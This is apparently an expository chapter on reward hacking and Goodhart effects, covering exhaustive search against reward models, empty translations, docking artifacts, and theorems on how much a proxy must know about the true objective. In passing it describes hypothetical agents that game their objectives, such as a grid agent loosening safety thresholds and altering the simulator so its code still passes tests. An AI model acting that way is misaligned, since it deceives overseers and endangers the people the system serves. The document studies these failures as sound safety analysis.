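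Sampling usually misses rare candidates, while exhaustive search scores every candidate. A candidate with base probability $p$ appears at least once in $n$ draws with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 63% at $n=1/p$ and close to zero when $n$ is much smaller. If a reward model badly overrates a text that the language model would write once in $10^{40}$ outputs, best-of-60,000 will in practice never return it, but exhaustive search will find it. A policy that always returns that text has a KL divergence of about 92 nats from the language model, compared with 10 for best-of-60,000. In the example with three outputs, the bad answer was almost certain to be selected only after a few hundred draws, but exhaustive search selects it immediately.

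### Scoring every short text

Suppose an engineer has a reward model trained on 300,000 pairwise comparisons and enough computation to score every text of up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments). With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ such texts. The comparisons cover at most 600,000 of them, and most of the others look nothing like the training texts.

Suppose also that $10^{30}$ of the texts are sensible answers, whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and that the rest are nonsense worth −3 each. The proxy adds an independent standard normal error to every text. The highest-scoring sensible answer scores about 16.3 and is worth about 8. But the largest error among the nonsense texts is about 20.2, so the highest-scoring nonsense text scores about 17.2, and the search returns it. In the earlier table, best-of-10,000 with the same kind of proxy returned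 an answer worth 2.72, because the generator produced only sensible answers.

As in the earlier analysis, independent normal error doesn't make selection worse than picking at random from the texts searched. But the engineer is now searching all $10^{90}$ texts instead of a language model's outputs, and a random string of tokens is almost always nonsense, so doing no worse than a random pick is a much weaker guarantee.

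The result depends on how bad nonsense is relative to the size of the errors. If nonsense is worth −5 instead, its best score is 15.2 and the sensible answer wins. Raising the limit to 40 tokens squares the numbers of sensible and nonsensical texts, and nonsense worth −5 then wins by about 0.4 points. The labels are the same, but the proxy now has to rank far more bad candidates below the sensible answer.

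Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. A real reward model gives similar scores to similar texts, so there are fewer independent chances for a large error, but the model may overrate many similar bad texts together. In either case, the engineer's difficulty is recognising a good answer, since the list already contains every good answer of that length.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this experiment in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and had ten public reward models each score every token in their vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including fragments of computer code, emoji and blank spaces. A model with 2 billion parameters gave its top scores to sensible words such as "love", "felicity" and "wonder", so for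 that model, at least, exhaustive search over answers of this length did not produce nonsense.

There were still signs of model error. "Sonder", a rare word, outscored "wonder" as the greatest thing ever and also scored highly as the worst thing ever. On a list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, "Unconditional love" came first for five of the ten models, "Sports bra" for one with 8 billion parameters, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Volunteers on a ranking website had ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average. The question has no correct answer and the volunteers were not a representative sample, so a difference from their ranking doesn't prove a mistake. The disagreement among the models is stronger evidence of error, because all ten are supposed to estimate the same thing. It also means that the choice of model changes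 which candidate an exhaustive search returns.

Christian and colleagues couldn't enumerate every longer answer, so they used an algorithm that swaps tokens to raise the score. Many of the winning sequences were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. The published two- and three-token runs covered only one of the ten models, but the change from sensible single words to odd sequences is what we would expect from the calculation above.

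### The empty translation

The clearest case of exhaustive search over whole sentences comes from machine translation. A neural translation model gives each possible translation $y$ of a sentence $x$ a probability, which it builds up one token at a time:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{j}\log P(y_j\mid y_1,\ldots,y_{j-1},x)$$

Translation programs use this probability as a proxy for quality and look for the translation that maximises it. They usually rely on beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations by one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. Greedy search keeps just one. Either method can discard the beginning of the most probable translation because its first few tokens are less probable than the alternatives.

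Stahlberg and Byrne's search is exact because it discards only translations that cannot be the model's most probable one. Their program first runs beam search and uses the log-probability of the result, say −10, as a lower limit. It then explores translations depth-first, following one beginning as far as it can before trying the next. Every token has a probability below 1, so each addition lowers the total. Once a partial translation falls below −10, no continuation can bring it back up, so the program drops that branch. When it finds a complete translation with a better score, say −9, it raises the limit to −9 and drops more branches. To raise the limit early, the program always tries ending the sentence before adding another word.

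They ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-German test set. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation and penalises translations that are too short.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
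| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave an empty translation a higher probability than any other for more than half of the sentences. Beam search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. The problem was smaller in the strongest of the four systems tested, which had a BLEU score of 31.7 with beam search, but the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8% of the sentences. Long sentences were affected most, and with the main system the empty translation was the most probable for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

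Requiring translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length ruled out empty ones, but many of the translations the search chose were only slightly longer than that minimum. A second set of experiments therefore controlled length more closely. These searches were slower because longer translations have lower probabilities, which lets the program drop fewer branches. The results below therefore cover only 48.3% of the test set. The scores are higher than those in the previous table and shouldn't be compared with them.

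| What the program maximised | Search method | BLEU | Length relative to the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Beam search, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Probability | Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Probability, at the length beam search chose | Exact | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Probability, at the human translation's length | Exact | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Log-probability divided by length | Beam search, width 10 | 36.3 | 1.03 |
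| Log-probability divided by length | Exact | 36.4 | 1.03 |

At a fixed length, exact search did no harm, so the damaging model error lies mostly in comparing translations of different lengths. Dividing the model's score by length (length normalisation) recovered most of what exact search had lost. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that this doesn't fix the underlying fault, because exact search still scored below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But beam search with length normalisation scored about the same as exact search, so removing search errors did no harm once scores were normalised. This comparison used only the easier half of the test set, so the result may not hold for long sentences.

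### Explanations of the beam search curse

Translations start to get worse before the search is exhaustive. Widening the beam finds more probable translations, but beyond some width their quality falls, a problem engineers call the beam search curse. *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) reports BLEU scores on 1,000 English-French sentences of 36.4 at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500.

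One explanation is that the model is biased towards short outputs. Stahlberg and Byrne cite an argument that a model trained to predict one token at a time has difficulty estimating the total probability of all the possible longer outputs when it assigns a probability to ending now. Poor calibration, meaning probabilities that don't match real frequencies, could have the same effect. On this view, the solution is a better model, and search errors only hide the fault.

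Meister and colleagues ask instead why beam search works. They show that greedy search finds the exact maximum of a different score,

$$\log P(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_t\left(u_t-u_t^{\min}\right)^2$$

in the limit of very large $\lambda$. Here $u_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, minus its log-probability, and $u_t^{\min}$ is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. They prove a similar result for beam search. They connect this preference with a hypothesis from cognitive science that people favour sentences in which information is spread evenly.

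A translation example from *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows how such a penalty can help. The source is a Chinese headline about a bombing that killed four people in a Thai tourist area. The model assigns an empty translation a log-probability of −7.91 and a good twelve-token translation −9.60. The empty translation scores higher, but all its surprisal falls in a single step. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared surprisals, one of the alternatives that Meister and colleagues tested, lowers its score to about −14.2. If the good translation's surprisal is spread evenly across its tokens, its score falls only to about −10.4, so it now ranks above the empty one.

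With such penalties, BLEU stayed near 36 even at a beam width of 500. This supports the claim that beam search adds something useful. It supports the explanation from cognitive science less clearly, because the two penalties that measure evenness most directly did worst among those tested. The better ones also penalise any single large surprise, so they may work mainly by discouraging the model from ending too early. The explanation also doesn't rule out model error. It holds that beam search makes a correction by accident, and once engineers add that correction to the score, a thorough search does much less harm.

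The third explanation is that the most probable output is the wrong thing to look for, even if every probability is correct. In the headline example, the model would produce the empty translation about once in 2,700 samples. It spreads the remaining probability over so many translations that none is as likely as the empty one.

Yoshida and colleagues calculate how little contamination this requires. Suppose that $N$ good outputs are equally likely, and that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfectly trained model prefers a bad output as soon as

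$$\frac{\epsilon}{10}>\frac{1-\epsilon}{N}$$

With 20 possible translations of a short sentence, more than a third of the data would have to be bad. With $2^{100}$ possible abstracts for a scientific paper, a bad fraction of about $8\times10^{-30}$ is enough, and the model would still write good abstracts nearly every time.

Their measurements agree with this account. As sentences get longer, a translation model assigns a lower probability to the empty translation, yet that translation is more often the most probable one, because the number of possible translations grows faster than its probability falls. But this shows only that a model isn't necessarily badly trained when its most probable output is bad. Whether the model also overestimates the probability of empty translations would depend on how often they occur in comparable data. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of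 methods for generating text, mentions a related argument that the most probable output may have such a low probability that small estimation errors determine which output it is.

If probability is the wrong target, one remedy is minimum Bayes risk decoding. It chooses the output with the highest expected similarity to a random output of the model:

$$y^*=\arg\max_y\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid x)\,\mathrm{sim}(y,y')$$

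Suppose a model gives an empty translation a probability of 4% and each of 32 good translations 3%. Any two different good translations have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of zero to the empty one. The empty translation is the most probable, but its expected similarity to a translation drawn from the model is only 0.04, compared with 0.77 for each good translation. A program could therefore search all 33 exhaustively and still pick a good one if it ranked them by expected similarity, which uses the same probabilities but is a better measure of translation quality. The choice still depends on the similarity measure, which is itself a proxy.

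### The most probable outputs of large language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended the exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters by reducing the memory it needs. They ran it on 1,000 instructions written by people. For LLaMA, a general language model from Meta, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%.

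Further training therefore made the top-scoring output much less likely to be empty, but other bad outputs also scored highest. Alpaca's top output was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions. Guanaco's top outputs often copied part of the instruction, and LLaMA's often repeated it. When LLaMA's top output was not empty, the instruction usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Open-ended requests were more likely to have an empty top output, as the third explanation predicts.

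The same work gives evidence that good outputs rank just below the bad ones. For translation and for short stories, the most probable output of a given length was almost always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence. The exact searches went only up to 12 tokens. For LLaMA, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise outputs that a reward model rated highly, and used it to guide beam search. Human raters preferred the guided outputs 55.0% of the time and the ordinary ones 30.5%. Beam search is not exhaustive, and the guided version combined two proxies, so the result doesn't show what the highest-scoring output of the combination would look like.

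These are small models from 2023. The calculation about contaminated data gives a reason to expect larger models to have bad favourites too, because better training doesn't remove rare bad examples from the distribution the model learns. But the fall from 70.7% to 7.7% shows that the training data matters a great deal.

Seeking the most probable output can also be better than sampling. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a random spelling mistake. A sampled story contains ten mistakes on average and has none only about once in 38,000 draws. The most probable story has none, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than any misspelling. Maximising probability removes these errors because they are varied and individually improbable, but it can still select an empty output, which is the same every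 time.

### Billions of molecules

Exhaustive search is routine in drug discovery. A docking program estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, and chemists then synthesise and test some of the highest-scoring molecules. Suppliers also list molecules that nobody has made yet but that they could readily make. These lists grew from 3.5 million molecules in 2016 to more than 29 billion in 2023, according to *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023).

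The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily as the lists grew. The score of the best molecule improved faster, but when Lyu and colleagues examined the leaders, they found molecules that the program had modelled wrongly rather than exceptionally good fits. In a search of 1.3 billion molecules for one protein, more than 98% of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. Such errors almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

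The errors became visible only in large searches because their number grows with the length of the list. Suppose the program badly overrates one molecule in 100,000, and a laboratory can test 100. A list of a million molecules contains ten such errors, which take up a tenth of the tests. A list of a billion contains 10,000, which can take up all 100 tests. Checks on small samples would rarely reveal the fault. It also differs from one protein to another, so fixing the program for one target may not help with the next.

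Lyu and colleagues propose testing molecules from a wider range of ranks. In their simulations, taking 20 molecules from each of five ranges within the top million reduced the share of errors in large searches from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The laboratory tests fewer of the highest-scoring molecules this way, but those ranked a little lower may be just as likely to bind.

Larger searches can still find better drugs. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million for the same protein. The larger search led to more potent molecules, and several had strong effects in functional tests, while none from the smaller search did. The comparison is weak because chemists tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search. Still, a larger search plausibly helps here, because docking scores carry information about binding and the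 lists contain only molecules that a supplier could make. They therefore leave out most of the odd candidates that a list of all possible texts would include.

### Spending the computation on the evaluator

Exhaustive search alone causes none of these failures. If the proxy equals the true objective, exhaustive search returns the best candidate. If no score differs from the true value by more than $\epsilon$, the regret is at most $2\epsilon$, because the winner can be overrated by at most $\epsilon$ and the best candidate underrated by at most $\epsilon$. This bound requires a limit on every candidate's error, which a small average error doesn't provide. *A Database for Large-Scale Docking and Experimental Results* describes learned models whose predictions correlated well with docking scores overall but still failed to pick out the top 0.01%.

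Comparing unlimited search with a fixed proxy is sometimes unfair, because anyone who has enough compute to score every candidate could presumably also use a better evaluator. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) changed how a translation model learns, without giving it more translations. Their version scores each possible next token separately instead of dividing a total probability of 1 among all tokens, so several correct translations can all score highly. In German-English translation with the usual training, exact search had a BLEU score of 23.7 and beam search had 39.6. With the new training, exact search had 39.1 and beam search had 39.3.

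Across the other five translation directions, exact search with the new training still scored 0.6 to 2.3 points below beam search, a far smaller loss than before. The result depended on a setting that controls how strongly training penalises tokens absent from the human translation. Exact search worked well at a low value, but at a higher one it again returned translations that were too short. The researchers also designed the method after others had shown how exact search fails, whereas an engineer working with an unfamiliar proxy may not know which fault to correct.

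Computation can also check the leading candidates more carefully. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports that, in retrospective tests on nine proteins, slower physical calculations lowered the ranks of high-scoring molecules that didn't bind. The calculations can do this because the behaviour of molecules follows from known physics, which the docking program simplifies to save time. But more computation doesn't guarantee a better ranking. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* found that newer models, which predict how a protein and a molecule fit together, did not reliably separate binders from non-binders in the results of three large docking searches.

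The computation needed for searching also keeps falling. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering more than 75% of the high-scoring molecules in retrospective tests on eight proteins, while docking less than 5% of each list. An agent can thus come close to the result of an exhaustive search without running one, and could use any computation it saves to check the top-scoring candidates.

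For helpfulness, or any other objective that depends on people's judgement, the limit is the evidence. More computation can extract more from 300,000 comparisons, but it can't reveal preferences that can't be inferred from the comparisons and the agent's other knowledge. In principle, an agent could compute the posterior mean of every text and return the highest. By the earlier result on posterior means, no other rule using the same evidence would do better on average, even over all $10^{90}$ texts, provided that the prior is right. In the thought experiment, such an agent would disregard the score of 17.2 and choose the sensible answer if it knew which texts are nonsense and that nonsense is worth −3. Computation would let it apply that knowledge to every text, but the knowledge would have to come from the prior or from further evidence.

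## How much must be known about the objective before full optimisation is safe

According to one argument in AI safety, people can't in practice give an agent enough knowledge to recognise every bad option, so a sufficiently capable agent that maximises any fixed proxy will produce very bad outcomes. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the proxy is imperfect and never changes, that the agent searches a very wide range of options and finds the one the proxy ranks highest, and that most of the options that could rank highest are bad.

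### Unforeseen maxima

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes an early version of the problem. A programmer thinks of several plans, sees that the one scoring highest on a proposed goal is good, and expects an AI with that goal to carry it out. But the AI searches a larger set of plans and finds one that scores higher and is much worse.

In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much its compression of sensory data improves over time, and expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The stream looks random and can't be compressed until the key is revealed, and then it shrinks to almost nothing, so the compression gain is huge. The empty translations that exact search returned are a real case of the same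 kind.

A companion essay, *Edge instantiation*, makes the stronger claim that for most goals anyone might write down, the highest-scoring option is an extreme one. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the explanation that maximising some variables tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. In its example, an AI told to fill a cauldron scores more for more water, so it floods the workplace. If the designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the rest. If they give full marks for four buckets and no extra credit for more, it keeps adding water to raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%.

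These imagined failures don't prove that most goals behave this way. Russell's observation applies when the score keeps rising with some quantity and getting more of it uses up something else. A goal that peaks at an ordinary value gives no reason to keep increasing that quantity, and a proxy learned from examples may peak close to them. In the exhaustive search over single tokens, one reward model gave its top scores to "love" and "wonder". The essay also explicitly assumes that human values are complex. If they were simple, designers could write them down in full, and the extreme option would be the one people want.

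### Leaving out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn part of this argument into a theorem. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value and give the agent a proxy that covers only some of them. The conditions are:

- The true value rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it covers. Both are continuous.
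- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses more of them.
- For any level of true value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- The agent eventually brings the proxy as high as it can go.

Then, for any level of true value, the agent ends at or below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This happens because the agent can reduce any omitted attribute that is above its minimum and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove, conversely, that without the third condition there is an incomplete proxy that an agent can maximise while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

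Suppose the true value is the sum of four attributes, with the constraint $e^a+e^b+e^c+e^d\le 4$. The best state has all four at zero. Optimising a proxy that counts only $a$ and $b$ drives $c$ and $d$ to their minimum. If that minimum is −10, $a$ and $b$ end at 0.69 each and the true value is −18.6. If it is −100, the true value is −198.6. Lowering the minimum from −10 to −100 raises the proxy by less than 0.0001, so this result needs an agent that will do enormous damage to the true value for a negligible gain in the proxy.

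It also needs a proxy that gives no weight to $c$ and $d$. If each has 1% of the weight of $a$ or $b$, the true value at the proxy's maximum is −6.5, even with no minimum. With 10%, it is −2.2. A reward model scores the whole answer rather than a short list of attributes, so its score probably responds to some attributes its designers never listed, though not always in the right direction.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the first two start at 1 and the others at 7, for a total of 16. An agent that maximises revenue and quality, reducing the other two equally, first raises the total to 20 and then lowers it to 14.1. This is overoptimisation, but the loss is modest.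 The paper says the example meets the theorem's conditions, but strictly it doesn't, because raising a negative attribute towards zero reduces its square and so frees resources. No attribute can fall below −10, so the true value can't become arbitrarily low.

A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe an agent that must pass through an intermediate state with negative reward to reach its goal. Suppose it waits 100 steps on average, receives −1 for a step in the intermediate state and 200 at the goal, and then starts again. It earns about 1.95 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 10, because people like to see progress. The agent can stay there forever, earning 10 per step on the proxy while its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. Van Roy mentions a similar failure in the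 video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on human comparisons stopped at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. But correcting one number fixes the proxy in the first example, so a terrible outcome doesn't by itself show that a safe objective is hard to specify.

### Random actions and random objectives

In March 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy asked how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, an outcome is the whole stream of observations that follows from the agent's behaviour, and each outcome has a true value of at most 1. The agent knows exactly how its environment responds to every policy, or rule for acting, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

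Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. The "contemporary" value $V_0$ is the value achieved by the best policy that can be chosen without learning anything about the particular environment or objective. The "primordial" value $\bar V$ is what a fully capable agent achieves when it maximises an objective that contains no information about the true one. They expect $V_0$ to be much higher than $\bar V$. For example, an agent that made random edits to a power grid's software would mostly break its own code, and the usual tests would catch the faults. A capable agent rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passed, which could cause a catastrophic blackout.

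They define a catastrophe as an expected true value below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between $\bar V$ and $V_0$. A catastrophe in this sense need not mean the end of civilisation.

The low value of $\bar V$ is an assumption. It is reasonable if a random objective concerns every detail of the future, since the agent would then have reason to rearrange everything. But an agent whose random objective concerned only the pattern on one screen might satisfy it and leave the rest of the world alone.

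### The bound

The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. Let $p$ be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let $q=\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximises an uninformed objective. Theorem 1 states that a proxy $\hat r$ can keep a fully capable agent at or above the threshold only if its mutual information with the true objective $r^*$ satisfies

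$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac1p\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The bracketed term is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $q$. The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution and are independent of which outcomes are attainable. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows the environment.

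A toy case explains the formula. Suppose each outcome is safe, with a value of 1, with probability 0.01, and otherwise has a value of 0. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and make just one group attainable. The designer doesn't know which, but the agent does, and it picks the outcome with the highest proxy score in that group. To be safe half the time, the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of about half the groups. In any one group, raising the chance of a safe winner from 0.01 to 0.5 takes at least

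$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx 2.33\text{ bits}$$

Information about one group provides none about another, so the requirements add up to about 2.33 million bits. Spreading the safe winners unevenly across groups doesn't lower this total, because the number of bits needed rises faster and faster as the chance of a safe winner increases.

This is 291 kilobytes, less than many photographs. In the toy world, a file of about 690 kilobytes would be enough. A designer could use it to list about 683,000 safe outcomes, at about 8 bits each, which gives a roughly even chance that at least one is attainable.

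The requirement changes enormously with attainability and much less with the baseline $q$. The table uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Highest attainability | Bits needed if q = 0.01 | Bits needed if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 233 | 897 |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million (291 kB) | 9.0 million (1.1 MB) |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion (291 MB) | 9.0 billion (1.1 GB) |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion (291 GB) | 9.0 trillion (1.1 TB) |

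Each comparison label carries at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues carry at most 38 kilobytes, which is too little for an attainability of one in a million. However, a reward model normally starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing. That writing contains an unmeasured amount of information about what people value, which also counts under the theorem.

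Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher figure for a coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan would list millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem concerns the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it. A book may take a megabyte to store, but if one book in a hundred is suitable, picking out a suitable one takes only about seven bits. For the bracket to reach one terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, $q$ would have to be about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$. It might be that low if nearly all possible observation streams are worthless noise. But no agent could bring most of that noise about, so the attainable outcomes would not be the random sample of all outcomes that the theorem assumes.

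### When outcomes resemble one another

If the values of outcomes are independent, learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about another that differs only in the timestamp on a log file. To allow some generalisation, Marklund and colleagues divide the outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The same bound holds, except that $p$ is now the highest attainability of any cell.

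They argue that this may not help much. If an environment makes either all the outcomes in a cell attainable or none of them, reaching the cell is as hard as reaching any one outcome in it, and $p$ stays the same.

The bound of 2.33 million bits is for the least favourable case. Suppose instead that each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. A cell with a thousand members is then attainable in about one in a thousand environments, and the bound falls to about 2,330 bits. A cell with a million members is attainable in about 63% of environments, and the bound is 3.7 bits. The bound can therefore be prohibitive or trivial, depending on how attainability varies within a cell.

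For a power grid, a natural cell might be "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt". Countless detailed histories fit this description, and a capable agent could bring about at least one of them in almost any environment. Designers also know in advance that this cell is good, whereas in the theorem every cell has the same prospects. The difficulty is expressing the cell so that the agent can't satisfy it in some unwanted way, such as by falsifying the injury reports. This is again the problem of unforeseen maxima, and the theorem can't be used to determine how many there are, because its cells have perfectly sharp boundaries, unlike real concepts.

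The bound depends only on the most attainable outcome or cell, so a single easily attained one makes it weak. A weak bound doesn't prove that a safe objective is easy to specify, because the easily attained outcome might be bad.

### Agents that fall short of the maximum

Theorem 1 assumes complete knowledge of the environment and perfect optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that machine learning never produces a model that fully satisfies its training objective. A finite network can't represent every function, finite data don't determine the right one, and training stops before it finds the best fit. The theorem therefore doesn't apply literally to any trained system. Maier and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because each error also makes the system's behaviour differ from what its developers wanted.

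How much this matters depends on what the errors do. They may protect against a bad proxy if they are like search errors in translation, but they add to the problem if training gives the system a different goal that it pursues competently. Marklund and colleagues say their results cover any objective that current development methods produce. But they acknowledge that developers usually deploy a system with frozen parameters, so it may not be explicitly maximising anything, and they leave open when such systems are safe.

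Another objection is that developers may have to largely solve reward hacking before they can reach extreme capabilities, so a very capable system might not have a badly flawed objective. A reader suggested this in a comment on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The reader leaned towards this view but was ready to abandon it. It is plausible for failures that make a product useless, such as code that passes tests without working, but less so for failures that nobody notices, because those don't prevent developers from training stronger systems.

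### Goldilocks' Law

If full optimisation is dangerous, a limited amount may still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove one such result and call it Goldilocks' Law. Let $P_0$ choose evenly among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose a distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy score}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

The setting $\lambda$ measures selection pressure, as $1/\beta$ does in penalised reinforcement learning. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value. Under these assumptions, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ give an expected true value above $V_0$.

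The proof uses a proxy equal to $\eta$ times the true value plus independent normal noise. A small enough $\eta$ brings the information below any limit. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the expected true value initially grows at a rate equal to $\eta$ times the average variance of true value among the policies in $P_0$. This rate is positive, so a little pressure helps. Suppose two policies look equally good in advance, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.8. The variance is 0.01, so with $\eta=0.1$ the expected true value initially rises by 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$.

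The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement, but not that the improvement will be useful. It also concerns a proxy built for the purpose, with errors unrelated to the true value. A real proxy may overrate bad options from the start, in which case even slight optimisation pressure does harm, as in Wahi's example of a common output that the proxy overrates.

The theorem also doesn't establish a single curve that climbs to a peak and then collapses. The penalised agent can't use a policy outside the set that $P_0$ draws from, because the divergence would be infinite. However large $\lambda$ becomes, the agent becomes the unlimited agent of Theorem 1 only if every policy looks equally good in advance, as in the toy case. Otherwise, the two theorems describe agents with different options, and together they don't establish where optimisation becomes dangerous.

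Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate this point in advance and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. They also consider the worst kind of Goodhart failure a plausible default, since errors in real objectives are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better result. The earlier examples support the worry about hidden errors, but they don't show how common the worst kind is. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a post introducing a 2024 conference paper, describes an early-stopping method that provably avoids the decline. Any such guarantee depends on assuming some limit on how far the proxy departs from the true objective. Without that limit, the true objective could be the exact opposite of the proxy, and even the first step of optimisation would do harm.

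### Objectives that change

All these results assume that somebody specifies the objective once. A reader disputes this premise in a comment on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, which makes a similar case for catastrophe. The reader argues that an AI's goals might point to concepts that the AI refines over time, partly from human feedback. Such an agent could start with little information about the true objective and acquire more as it worked. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this agent, because the theorem concerns only the information in the proxy before the agent learns about its environment.

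Marklund and colleagues similarly suggest that the designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from its environment what the designer wants. They haven't proved that this prevents catastrophe and leave the question for future work.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a result of this kind in their own model. At regular intervals, a person gives the agent a new proxy that covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently adds the most true value. If a proxy can cover k attributes, the true value improves at every stage until the top k + 1 attributes are all equally worth increasing. But the agent must change the world slowly compared with how often the person replaces the proxy, and it must never waste resources. If it may waste them, it can destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy,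 and only switching it off at once is guaranteed to avoid a loss. The person must also know the true value of small changes from the present state, which is much less than knowing the whole objective but more than people know about a plan too complicated for them to judge.

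## Repeated sampling with tests and verifiers

For some tasks, people can check an answer far more easily than they can produce one. A programmer who can't find a bug can still run a program's tests, and a proof checker can confirm a proof that took years to find. Easy checking makes it practical to search for an answer by having a language model generate many candidates. A verifier (a test or another model) accepts or rejects each one, and the engineer keeps one that passes.

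### Coverage and selection

Repeated sampling requires at least one sample to be correct and the engineer to select a correct one. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts needs about 460 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer. Selection depends on the verifier.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage and answer selection separately, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. On 128 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44%, all but two problems, at 10,000. The researchers then tried to select the right answer by majority vote, by the highest reward-model score and by a vote weighted with those scores. Over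 the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems answered correctly to 41.41%. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples doesn't change the result.

Coverage can overstate what a better verifier would achieve, because it counts any sample with the right final answer, including a lucky guess. Pythia-160M, a very small model, answered 0.27% of MATH questions correctly with one sample but reached 57% coverage with 10,000, probably in part by guessing. Guessing seems less important for the larger model. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its correct solutions to easier school problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90%, so a better verifier would have had valid solutions to pick out.

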